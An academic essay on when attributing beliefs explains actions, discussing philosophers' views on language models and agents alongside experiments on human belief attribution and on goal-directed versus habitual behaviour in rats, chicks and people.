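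His best example for explaining action is a nursing robot. Someone moves a patient's pills while the robot is away. At pill time it rolls to the drawer where it left them, finds them gone, asks whether anyone has moved them and starts to search. We can explain the trip to the drawer by the robot's false belief* that the pills are there. We can also use that belief* to predict other behavior, such as that the robot won't hold out an empty hand to the patient. Belief* therefore satisfies the error and information requirements about as well as Schwitzgebel's account of human belief does. It has the same trouble with selection, because if the robot also believes* that its charger is beside the drawer, its dispositions may not settle which belief* explains the trip.

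Shevlin also treats belief as a fairly "shallow" concept, meaning that it depends little on how a system works inside. Mental imagery is a deeper concept. Some people who report having no mental images can still tell whether one shape is a rotated version of another, and we say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind. Shevlin suggests that language models may be minimal agents with belief-like states that vary along several dimensions, such as how readily they respond to evidence and how widely they enter into reasoning. A chess computer would score low on the second dimension because its "beliefs" are only about chess. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but for explaining an action, a high overall score matters less than whether the state responds to evidence about the particular means and end involved.

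### Systems that only answer questions

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns against taking talk of what AI systems believe or know too literally. He imagines asking Bob, a person, and BOT, a simple question-answering program, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". The language model inside BOT only works out which words are likely to follow others, even though it is natural to say that BOT, like Bob, knew the answer. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not the same as knowing anything about stars.

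Shanahan also argues that BOT as a whole has no beliefs about the world in the full sense, because a system can have them only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world. Bob can revise his beliefs by looking at a map or arguing with a friend. BOT has no way to check what it says, and it does not know that a person is asking. Containing the fact about Burundi is not enough for believing it, since an encyclopedia contains it too.

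Shanahan did not mean to rule out beliefs in machines. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not what belief really is. He thinks the word is most naturally used to make sense of creatures that find things out and change what they do, such as someone who checks whether a pot is full and reports back. The word fits better as engineers give a system cameras, tools and a body, real or virtual. It fits the party planner to some degree. The planner gets only written descriptions of its town, but these can include unexpected information, and it can revise its plans.

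Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, reaches a different conclusion about chatbots by adopting the intentional stance. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married. It said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. By this standard, ChatGPT has millions of beliefs.

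Desires are harder to attribute to a chatbot than beliefs are. People speak to inform, warn or persuade, and they want to do so because they are social creatures with needs. A chatbot has no needs that informing anyone would meet. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, which we can predict by supposing that it wants only to play chess. He proposes that a chatbot wants only to play the "chat game", in which each move is a reply that would be cooperative in human conversation. On this account, ChatGPT said "Berdychiv" because it believed that this was a good move, and it believed that because it believed that Balzac was married there. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

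Frankish's belief explanation thus even includes a means-end belief, but that belief explains very little, because every answer has the same purpose and is the same kind of step towards it. We could replace "it believed that this was a good move" with "it was ready to give this reply" and lose almost nothing. A system that only answers questions may give us plenty of evidence about what it believes but few actions for those beliefs to explain.

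Shanahan describes SayCan, a robot system that chooses steps towards a goal, such as clearing up a spill. A language model scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be for the task. A separate part uses the robot's sensors to estimate which actions are currently possible, and the system combines the two scores to choose what to do next. The usefulness score plays much of the role of a means-end belief, because it connects finding a sponge with clearing up the spill and can be wrong. Shanahan is cautious about using the word "belief" here, partly because the model learned language from text alone and the robot uses language for so little, but the system's design connects the act with the goal whatever we call that connection.

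Frankish could extend his account to the party planner by saying that the model is still playing the chat game, in the role of a Smallville character. But we could not predict visits to the neighbours from a desire to play the chat game. To predict those, we need the goal of holding a party and some belief about how to bring one about. That is a reason to attribute both, by Frankish's own test of predictive usefulness.

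### Is belief redundant?

Engineers can describe exactly what a language model does. It turns a text into numbers, transforms them through many layers of calculation, and gives each possible next word a probability. This process produced every line of the party planner's plans. The description includes nothing about parties or beliefs about them. If it is complete, a belief seems to have nothing left to explain, and talk of belief only makes the machine sound more like us than it is.

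Shevlin answers with a distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in *Vision* (1982). We can describe what an information-processing system is for, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. The sense of temperature, for example, tells us whether we are too hot or too cold. It compares signals from two kinds of sensor, and nerves carry the signals. None of these descriptions makes the others false or useless. A complete description of Ana's neurons wouldn't mention the boiler either, so if the argument showed that the party planner has no beliefs, it would also show that Ana has none. A follower of Kim might accept that her beliefs have no causal power of their own. But most people who deny that machines have beliefs think that Ana's belief explains why she flipped the switch.

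Shevlin takes a causal version of the argument more seriously. Language models say that they have thoughts and feelings because they learned from human writing, which is full of such remarks. We would expect them to say this whether or not it was true, so their saying it is poor evidence. We can extend the point to what agents do. Stories about parties contain hosts who invite people and ask what they would enjoy, so the party planner may have continued a familiar story without any belief about what invitations achieve.

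This seems to me the strongest of the sceptical arguments. It means that we can't infer a means-end belief from a familiar sequence of acts. The belief may still be present, because where it came from is a separate question from what it does now, and people also learn from others how to give parties.

A better test would involve an unfamiliar way of getting people to a party. Suppose the resident's memory stream records that people in this town come to a party only if the host leaves a blue stone on their doorstep. Few stories about parties include anything like this. If the resident began leaving blue stones, and stopped on hearing that the custom had ended, a belief about the stones would explain its behaviour better than the stories would. McCarthy suggested a similar test in 1979, in which a machine's output is a deliberate action if different intentions would have led to a different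 output.

### How steady an agent has to be

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have dispositions to act that are robust enough for belief and desire. They don't think it matters that many models can only produce text, because a person whose whole life took place in writing could still have beliefs, and some models control robots. They describe an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder tended to make higher offers when it later played the proposer.

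Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write code, run tests and try something else when the tests fail, often following a plan that they have written out. It is natural to say that such an agent edited a file because it believed that the error was there. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless raise several doubts:

- The agent's goals come from the user.
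- Each session starts afresh, with no memory of earlier ones.
- Training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all shape the agent's behaviour, so its apparent goals may be a patchwork.
- A small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour.

Borrowed goals are a weak objection to explaining a system's actions by its beliefs. A builder's goals on a job also come from the client, but the builder still digs a trench in order to lay a pipe. Memory matters more for some explanations than for others. An agent that forgets everything overnight cannot have a belief that explains what it does over a year, but it might have one that explains the edit it made a minute ago. The objection about memory mostly doesn't apply to the party planner, because it has a memory stream.

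Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, as Goldstein and Levinstein agree. If an agent looks for the error in one file when we say "please fix this" and in another when we say "fix this, please", its belief about the error does not explain where it looked. They suggest that each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This would explain why the same model cares about chess in one conversation and poetry in another, but not why its behaviour is erratic within a session. They also suggest that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things that it does not believe. That could be true, but almost any output might please someone, so the suggestion explains little unless we can also use it to predict the outputs.

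### Consciousness and moral standing

A belief could explain what a machine does even if the machine had no experiences and we had no moral obligations to it. Schwitzgebel connects belief with consciousness, but he introduced belief* so that people could explain what robots do without deciding whether robots are conscious. Shevlin sets consciousness aside, and Shanahan regards it as a far harder subject than belief.

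Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if language agents have desires, things can go well or badly for them, and we may be able to wrong them. They draw on a popular theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. They deny that wellbeing requires consciousness. They imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and then give it a single unchanging experience of a white field. It seems odd, they say, that this experience should suddenly make its achievements and satisfied desires good for it. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious, saying that beliefs and desires matter to whether a being can be harmed but that consciousness may be needed too.

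One can accept that the party planner has beliefs without accepting any of this. The moral argument also needs a stronger kind of desire than the explanation of the visits, which needs only a goal that guides them. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks that only satisfying genuine attractions makes a life go better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to whatever it reaches by reasoning from its basic goals. But someone wrote the goal of having a party into the party planner's backstory, so the planner did not reach it by reasoning.

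## Experiments on how people use beliefs to explain actions

Philosophers often defend an account of belief explanation by appealing to what seems natural to say about cases like Ana's. Experiments can test whether other people would say the same. They can show what people mean and do when they cite beliefs, but not what beliefs are, since people might explain actions well with a mistaken theory of belief or none. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, adds that the way people explain actions may not match their own theories of how they do it. Someone might say that beliefs are little mechanisms in the head but never use that idea when working out why a friend went to the fridge. Researchers therefore learn more from the explanations people give than from asking them what a belief is.

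### Sorting everyday explanations

Researchers can study explanations by collecting them in people's own words and sorting them by fixed rules, such as those in Malle's *F.EX* (2000). Coders first decide whether the speaker thought the behaviour was intentional. If the speaker thought it was unintentional, anything that explains it counts as a mere cause, even a desire. For example, when someone says that Anne worried about a test because she wanted to do well, that desire counts as a cause because she didn't choose to worry.

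Explanations of intentional actions mostly fall into three groups:

- A reason is something the agent had in mind in deciding to act, usually a belief or a desire.
- A causal history is the background to the agent's reasons, as when someone says that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy. Kim did not think, "I'm lazy, so I shouldn't vote."
- An enabling factor explains how the agent managed to do it, as when someone says that a student worked all night because she had plenty of coffee.

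Coders count a belief as a reason whether or not the speaker uses a word like "thought". "Anne refused the offer because it was too high" counts as citing Anne's belief that it was too high. Malle calls this an unmarked belief, and "because she thought it was too high" a marked one. Some of the coding rules are rather arbitrary. "I was in a hurry" counts as a desire to get somewhere quickly, but "I was late" counts as a belief, so small differences between the numbers of beliefs and desires coded may not mean much.

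In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson used this scheme in six studies to compare how people explain their own behaviour and other people's. In one study, 76 students talked in pairs about upsetting or confusing events, and the researchers picked out the explanations from their conversations. The table gives the average number of each kind of explanation per intentional action. Each pair of rows has a different base, so figures can be compared only within a pair.

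| Kind of explanation | Speaker's own actions | Other people's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| Causal histories | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Beliefs | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Desires | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Unmarked beliefs | 1.18 | 0.79 |
| Marked beliefs | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The students gave reasons far more often than causal histories, especially for their own actions. When they cited a belief, they usually stated its content as if it were a fact, without marking it as a belief with words like "I thought" or "she thought". They marked beliefs more often when explaining other people's actions than their own. In all six studies, people explaining their own actions gave more reasons relative to causal histories, more beliefs relative to desires, and more unmarked beliefs relative to marked ones than people explaining others' actions did, though not every difference was statistically significant.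 How often people marked beliefs varied more across the studies. In one, where students recalled behaviour they had tried to explain, they marked most of the beliefs they attributed to others.

Malle and colleagues suggest two reasons for marking a belief. A woman who turns on a sprinkler is thinking about the dry plants, not her own state of mind, so she will probably say "because the plants were dry". Someone watching her has to think about what she believes. "She thought" also lets speakers avoid endorsing the belief. If we say she turned on the sprinkler because she thought the plants were dry, we suggest that they may not have been. This fits Ana's case, where we have to mention her belief because the switch doesn't control the boiler.

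Another of the studies helps to show why belief explanations are informative. Students were recorded as they described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained what the other person had done. Strangers then listened to the recordings and explained the same behaviour. The students cited beliefs more often than desires, while the strangers did the reverse. Strangers can often guess what someone wants, because people want many of the same things, but beliefs tend to depend on details of a person's situation that a stranger doesn't know.

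People also choose explanations for their effect on the listener. When strangers were asked to make an agent look good, the average number of reasons they gave for an action rose from 1.04 to 1.81. How often people cite a belief is therefore not a simple measure of how often they think beliefs lead to actions.

### Beliefs or facts?

It is debatable whether someone who says "because the plants were dry" is citing a belief. The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler argue that people can explain an action by the facts that favoured it, without considering the agent's state of mind. Their argument begins with young children.

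Their main evidence comes from the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In a typical version, a child watches Sally put a toy in a box and leave the room. While she is away, someone moves the toy to a basket. Sally comes back for it, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look. Three-year-olds usually say the basket, where the toy is, but from about four, children usually say the box, where Sally thinks it is. According to Curry, the overall result holds across cultures, though the exact age varies. Much younger children also show some sensitivity to what others believe, but psychologists disagree about whether this involves attributing beliefs.

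Perner and Roessler propose that three-year-olds expect people to do what there is good reason to do, and that the reasons they consider are facts about the world. The children reason that Sally wants her toy and it is in the basket, so she should look in the basket. They are not answering at random or simply saying where the toy is. Perner and Roessler call this way of understanding people teleology. Like the philosophical accounts of that name, it starts from what an action is for, but it is a claim about how people think, not about what makes their explanations true. At about four, children learn to consider what there would be reason to do if things were as Sally believes them to be.

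Other research on children seems to conflict with this proposal. Curry describes work by the psychologist Henry Wellman, in which preschoolers explained nearly all intended actions by psychological states such as beliefs and desires. But a three-year-old who says "she wants her toy" may not be thinking about Sally's state of mind, and may mean only that Sally needs the toy or that it would be good for her to have it.

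Perner and his colleagues also think that adults usually explain actions by facts and consider mental states only in unusual cases. For example, we might say that a baker gets up at three because the bread has to be ready by seven. They point out that someone deciding whether to leave for a two o'clock meeting checks the time, not whether they believe it is two. Similarly, if Sally asked us where to look, we would tell her where the toy is, not where she thinks it is. But these last two examples show how people decide what to do and give advice rather than how they explain what others do, which is a different task because others may be wrong about the facts.

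A stronger criticism uses a test that Malle and colleagues describe. We can say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room. But if she didn't know he had helped, his help can't have been her reason. An explanation that mentions only a fact therefore seems to assume that the agent was aware of it. If this assumption makes it a belief explanation, adults give belief explanations very often.

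The test shows that the explanation requires Anne to know about Ben's help, but not that a speaker who gives it has thought about what Anne knows. "The window broke because a ball hit it" likewise makes no sense if the glass was unbreakable, yet someone can say it without thinking about the glass. Perner and his colleagues can also accept that people must have access to a fact before they act on it. The number of unmarked beliefs in the conversations therefore cannot settle the dispute, because the coding rules already classify these explanations as citing beliefs.

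The differences between how people explain their own actions and other people's are harder for teleology to explain. If adults explained everyone's actions by publicly available facts, we would expect them to explain their own and other people's in much the same way, but they give more causal histories for other people's actions. This may be because they know less about other people's circumstances, but Malle and colleagues found that people who knew the agent well gave no more reasons, relative to causal histories, than strangers did. Adults may well explain some actions by facts alone, but there is little evidence that they usually do.

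### Do people think of beliefs as inner causes?

Many psychologists say that people treat beliefs as causes of action, and often cite Davidson in support. Curry reviewed research by Malle and Wellman, by Ian Apperly on how people keep track of others' beliefs, and by Tania Lombrozo on explanation. He argues that none of it shows that people treat beliefs as inner causes, meaning parts of a mental mechanism that produces behaviour.

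His argument relies on the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between dependence and production. An effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. A cause produces an effect if it helps to bring it about, as a stone does when it breaks a window. If a guard falls asleep and a burglar forces the door, the burglary may depend on the guard's being asleep, but the burglar produces it.

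Curry accepts that people treat actions as depending on beliefs, and thinks that Ryle could accept this too. We might say that Ana flipped the switch because of her belief, and mean that the flip belongs to a pattern of behaviour, thought and feeling without which she would not have flipped it. What Curry denies is that there is evidence that people go further and think of beliefs as producing actions. He makes three main points:

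- Children who do well on false-belief tasks also tend to do well at reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. This is what we would expect if they think that actions depend on beliefs, whether or not they think that beliefs produce actions.
- Malle and Wellman found that people explain intentional actions by reasons and accidents by causes. Even preschoolers tend to explain a mistake by what someone believed and an accident by a physical cause. This shows that people distinguish reasons from other causes, not that they think of reasons as a special kind of inner cause.
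- Lombrozo found that when people explained intentional actions by their purposes, their judgments about causes followed dependence. It made little difference whether a process connected the cause to the effect. When people explained accidental behaviour by how it came about, both mattered.

Curry concludes that Ryle's view fits the evidence with one fewer assumption.

Lombrozo's result is weaker support than it looks, because people made causal judgments about agents who had acted, not about the agents' beliefs. Someone might think that a crime boss caused a death without going near the victim, and still think that a belief inside the boss produced the order to kill. The research on children doesn't settle the matter either, since Curry himself says that none of those experiments was designed to test whether people think of beliefs as inner causes. The lack of evidence from them therefore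 gives us little reason to think that people don't.

The best reply to Curry comes from cases where a second belief would have led to the same action. Ana, for example, believed that the switch controlled the boiler, but without that belief she would still have flipped it for the dog. Her action therefore did not simply depend on her belief about the boiler, yet it still seems right to say that she acted because of it. An experiment could describe cases like this and ask people which belief explains the action. If most people choose the belief about the boiler, they must be relying on something besides simple dependence. An obvious candidate is the thought that this belief led to the act and the other did not.

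Curry answers the related problem of selection. Patrick, a graduate student, fetches a bottle of meal-replacement drink because he believes it is filling, though he also believes it is delicious. Curry says that the problem arises only because we have described the action in too little detail. Patrick walks to the fridge hungrily, not gluttonously, and walking there hungrily manifests only his belief that the drink is filling.

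But if Patrick is hungry and also loves the taste, we need to know what makes his walk a hungry one rather than a gluttonous one. Curry agrees that the two could look and sound exactly alike. The natural answer is that hunger got Patrick off the couch. Curry allows this, since he says that an urge belonging to the pattern might produce the act, and that people who cite the belief might be referring indirectly to the urge. His review shows that psychologists have made an assumption without testing it, but the assumption may still be true.

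### Which beliefs people choose to mention

A person acts with many beliefs, most of which would be odd to mention in explaining the action. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, tested what makes people choose one belief over another when explaining an action. Forty-one people in the United States watched animations of a player trying to reach a treasure chest. Coloured doors blocked the way, each door needed a key of the same colour, and some keys were in closed boxes. The researchers made six maps with three versions of each. In many of them the player had a false belief, for example about what was in a box, and had to make a new plan.

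After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs. The instructions asked which statements felt "most natural to say when you see the player's actions". The researchers compared the rankings with three measures, which they calculated from a model of a player who usually takes a cheap route to the goal, given what the player believes. Here *b* is a statement about the player's beliefs:

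- Accuracy is the probability that *b* is true, given what the player has done and what the observer can see: P(*b* | actions, observations).
- Informativity is how much *b* would tell a listener who can see the game but has not drawn any conclusions from the player's moves. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the listener's probabilities after and before learning *b*. In this case it equals −log P(*b* | observations), so less expected statements are more informative.
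- Causal relevance is [(1 − N) × Nec]^α × [N × Suf]^β. Nec, for necessity, is the probability that the player would have acted differently if someone had made *b* false. Suf, for sufficiency, is the probability that the player would have acted the same way if someone had made *b* true. N, for normality, is how probable *b* was given what had happened earlier, and α and β are weights.

The measure includes normality because earlier studies found that people prefer to cite an unusual cause when several causes were all needed, and a normal one when any one of them would have been enough.

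An example with invented numbers shows how the measures differ. A player needs a blue key, has found box 2 empty, and walks to box 1 instead of box 3. Before the move, an observer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the player believes the key is in box 1. The player goes to box 1 with probability 0.9 if they believe this and 0.1 if they don't. After the move, the probability of the belief rises to (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. With both weights set to 1, the belief's causal relevance is (0.5 × 0.9) × (0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.2.

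| Measure | "The player thinks the blue key is in box 1" | "The player believes box 2 is empty" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 1 |
| Informativity | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Causal relevance | 0.2 | 0 |

The belief about box 2 is certain, because the player has just looked inside. That makes it the more accurate statement, but the listener learns nothing new from it. Its causal relevance is zero because N is 1, so 1 − N is 0.

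Ying and colleagues found that accuracy alone correlated at 0.36 with people's average rankings, and informativity alone at 0.43. Together, the two correlated at 0.68. Causal relevance alone correlated at 0.81, and adding the other two measures raised this only to 0.82. For comparison, one half of the participants' average rankings correlated at 0.94 with the other half's.

Causal relevance was clearly the best single measure, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers chose the weights that best fitted these same rankings, so the correlations don't show how well the measures would predict new rankings. The combination of accuracy and informativity also agreed with causal relevance in many of the animations, as in the example. The instructions mentioned the player's actions, which may have encouraged people to choose beliefs that explained those actions.

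The result is directly relevant to Curry's claim but doesn't refute it. Nec and Suf measure what would happen if someone changed the player's belief, which is the kind of change interventionists use to define causes. They therefore measure whether the action depends on the belief, not whether the belief produces it, and Curry already accepts that people treat actions as depending on beliefs. The study is good evidence that people care about this dependence when they choose which belief to mention. It did not test whether they also think of the belief as part of an inner mechanism.

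The measure would also work poorly when the player has a belief in reserve. If the player would have gone to box 1 anyway to look for a red key, the belief about the blue key would have a low Nec even if the player acted on it. The study also did not test how people work out an agent's purpose, because participants knew from the start that the player wanted the treasure. Given that purpose and the rules of the game, a belief about a key's location also connected walking to a box with reaching the chest.

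### Explaining what cars and robots do

People also explain what machines do by citing purposes. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for people at a crossing. Each of 54 participants watched seven animations and wrote four responses to each. They described what the blue car did and explained why it acted that way to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. The researchers called the blue car a "self-driving car" for half of the participants and a "car" for the rest.

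Another 382 people rated all the responses except the plain descriptions. They judged how satisfying, detailed and complete each one was, and how far it concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. This last rating was the best predictor of how highly people rated an explanation's quality. Even when the researchers had asked only for a description, 138 of 361 responses contained phrases about purpose, such as "waited to" or "in order to".

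Asking writers to explain the car's choice by its goal did not produce better explanations than asking how the situation had influenced it. Both produced better explanations than asking what changes would have made the car act differently. This suggests that people want more from an explanation than a statement of what the behaviour depended on. However, the difference was small, and the statements were mostly about traffic, not beliefs.

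The ratings did not detectably differ according to whether the writer had been thinking of a "car" or a "self-driving car". Gyevnar and colleagues take this to show that people are as willing to attribute mental states to autonomous vehicles as to human drivers. But the questions for the raters always mentioned a self-driving car, so the study does not show that they would have judged explanations of a human driver in the same way. The rating scale covered goals, desires and intentions, but not beliefs. Someone who says that the car stopped to let people cross attributes a purpose to it, but might not think that it believed anything about them. The researchers themselves say that people may find it convenient to talk as if machines had mental states without thinking that they do.

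Showing people the same behaviour with different explanations can help separate the effect of such language from the effect of the behaviour. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this. A simulated wheeled robot moves around a bookshop or a small house, and a language model generates explanations of what it is doing in one of three styles. When sent to the wellness shelf, the robot may say that it believes it knows the way, that the goal of its movement is to reach the shelf, or only what commands it is sending to its wheels. The researchers plan to show people a video with each kind of explanation, or with none, and compare the mental states they attribute to the robot. So far they have published sample conversations but no results from participants.

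The samples suggest two problems for such an experiment to avoid. First, the styles of explanation are not fully separate. The robot that was supposed to talk only about its mechanism replied "My goal is to arrive" when asked what its goal was. Second, the language model also helps choose the robot's actions, and the style of explanation is part of its input. Unless every participant sees the same recording, a change of style could change what the robot does as well as what it says.

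## Experiments on whether animals act on beliefs about what their acts achieve

Ana can tell us why she flipped the switch, though she may be wrong, but a rat can't tell us why it presses a lever. To find out whether it presses because of what pressing brings about, experimenters have to change what pressing achieves, or how much the rat wants the result, and see whether the rat then presses less. If it does, this nonverbal evidence suggests that something in the rat functions as a means-end belief.

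In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson defend a test they proposed in 1990 for whether an animal's act should be explained by a belief and a desire. They argue that it should be only if experiments show that the act comes from wanting some outcome and believing that the act gives access to it. An act meets their belief criterion if it depends on the causal relation between act and outcome, so that the animal does it less when it no longer brings the outcome. It meets their desire criterion if it depends on the outcome's current value to the animal. Psychologists call an act goal-directed if it meets both criteria, and a habit if a familiar sight or place triggers it whatever the outcome's current value.

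The criteria are deliberately strict. People are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning by saying that it wants the sun, and Heyes and Dickinson think such explanations are so hard to give up that scientists should decide beforehand what would count against them.

### A lever and a spoiled food

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported two experiments that used outcome devaluation, which makes a reward less attractive after an animal has learned how to get it. The design has three steps:

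1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods. Some rats came to dislike the food they had earned, and others the free food.
3. The rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing.

The rats that disliked the food they had earned pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food.

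Because the lever delivered no food in the last step, no rat had ever pressed it and received a food it already disliked, so the rats could not have learned by trial and error that pressing now brought something nasty. The result therefore rules out the idea that reward had only stamped in a tendency to press at the sight of the lever, because such a tendency would contain no information about which food followed. Some presses may still have come from such a tendency. Dickinson later recalled, in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, that some pressing continued despite the devaluation and that he and his colleague suspected it was habitual.

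*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which the animal can choose between two acts. A rat learns to get food pellets by pressing a lever and sugar solution by pulling a chain. After it eats or drinks its fill of one, it favours the act that earned the other reward. A general loss of appetite would not explain this, since it should affect both acts.

An animal can respond to the value of food without any belief about what its act achieves. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* points out that rats also poke their noses into a food tray less when the food has lost its value, and that they may only be reacting to signs of food. A rat might likewise press a lever less because the lever reminds it of food it no longer likes. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a later statement of the two criteria, therefore requires that the change in value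 affect behaviour through the relation between act and outcome.

### Food that comes anyway

Contingency degradation tests that relation directly. The experimenters leave the food as attractive as before but start giving it to the animal whether or not it presses. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use a standard measure of how much difference an act makes:

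ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

Suppose a rat has a 0.05 chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses, and no chance otherwise. Then ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenters also give it a 0.05 chance in the seconds when it doesn't press, ΔP falls to zero. Food still follows a press as often as before, but the rat would get just as much by not pressing.

Rats press less after this change. If each rewarded press simply strengthened the tendency to press, they should have kept pressing as before. However, they might press less only because the free food fills them up or keeps them busy eating. *Controlling one's world* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Marmosets learned two acts that earned different juices, and the experimenters then gave them free juice. The marmosets performed an act less when the free juice was the one it earned than when it was the other juice.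 Either juice would have filled and distracted them, so the difference depended on which juice the act earned.

An animal can also meet one criterion without the other. Some of the nose-poking rats received MK-801, a drug meant to disrupt their memory of the training. They still responded when the value of the food changed, but seemed less able to adjust when the relation between pressing and food changed. So pressing may pass the devaluation test without depending on anything like a belief about pressing.

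### The retreating food cup

Animals seem to walk towards food in order to get it. Hershberger (1986) tested this in *An approach through the looking-glass*, using 40 hungry chicks that were a few days old and had learned to eat from a particular cup. He put each chick in a narrow alley with the cup, and whenever the chick moved, a machine moved the cup in the same direction.

For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as they did but twice as far, so it drew away from any chick that walked towards it. A chick 20 centimetres from the cup could reach it only by walking 20 centimetres away, while the cup followed it for 40 centimetres. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, but had to walk further than usual. In half of each group only the cup moved, and in the other half everything else the chick could see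 moved with it. The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, each lasting up to a minute. The table gives the percentage of trials on which they reached the cup.

| What moved | Twice as far as the chick | Half as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| The cup and its surroundings | 22% | 94% |

When Hershberger switched the machine off at the end, the chicks that had so often failed reached the cup on at least 97% of trials, so they could walk well enough and wanted the food. Heyes and Dickinson take the earlier failures as evidence that chicks' approach to food does not depend on a belief that approaching will get them to it. A belief that tracked the real effect of walking should have changed over a hundred trials.

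Hershberger accepted that the chick had an intention, but thought it could choose only which thing to approach, not which movements to make. On his account, the chick aims to see the cup grow larger, and its legs automatically do whatever normally has that effect. When the cup's movement was reversed, the chick was like a thermostat wired backwards, which cools a house more the colder it gets. If he is right, an animal can have a purpose without a belief about the means, much as McGinn suggested about swallowing.

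One chick did learn to get the food. It moved sideways while looking at a piece of shiny tape above the cup, not at the cup, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was straight in front of it. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. The chick seems to have learned this sidestepping because it worked, which makes it a better candidate than ordinary approach for an act based on a belief. But the sidestepping could also have been a habit, and Hershberger did not test this by devaluing the food.

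### How pressing becomes a habit

After moderate training, rats press a lever less when the food it delivers has been devalued, but after much longer training they often keep pressing for food they no longer want. The usual explanation is that two systems control pressing. One uses what the rat has learned about the outcome. The other links the lever and its surroundings directly to the movement, and every rewarded press strengthens this link until the sight of the lever is enough to trigger pressing. However, López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 2002 study as evidence against the finding, and rats that have learned to choose between two acts can remain sensitive to the outcome even after long training.

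An overtrained rat may still believe that pressing the lever brings food but no longer act on that belief. The devaluation test is therefore useful for the selection requirement, since it can distinguish animals that merely have a belief from animals whose belief guides what they do.

Like other counterfactual tests, though, this one can give the wrong result when a backup cause is present. A rat may press because of its belief until the food loses its value, and only then press out of habit. The test would wrongly count all of its pressing as habitual.

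### The search for the same shift in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people develop habits in the same way. Thirty-one people lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys for two snacks, then ate their fill of one. Those who trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who trained for three days kept pressing.

Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts, two of them with Tricomi's task. In one of these two, participants trained for one day averaged 2,105 presses during training, and those trained for three days averaged 11,407. Both groups then shifted their pressing away from the snack they had eaten. In each group, the rate of pressing for that snack fell from its level at the end of training by about 1.4 presses a second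 relative to the rate for the other snack.

In another of the five experiments, students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so pressing one of the pedals no longer served any purpose. Students with 99 training trials were no more likely to keep pressing it than students with six.

Later studies at several sites, and another in a scanner, also found no effect of longer training. Most participants in both groups hardly adjusted their pressing, and the researchers suggested that even one day had been enough to form a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that many participants still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it straight away, and could have been saving it for later. In its experiment, which used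 money instead and made one of the rewards a loss, most of the 107 participants adjusted, however long they had trained. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

Experiments that changed the contingency have not revealed the shift either. Molinero and colleagues trained 50 students to press keys for coins when they saw certain shapes, with four times as much practice on one shape as on another. Pressing raised the probability of earning a coin by 0.6 during training (ΔP = 0.6) but lowered it by 0.3 in the test (ΔP = −0.3). Pressing fell from 90% to 38% of opportunities for the practised shape, and from 88% to 36% for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of practice.

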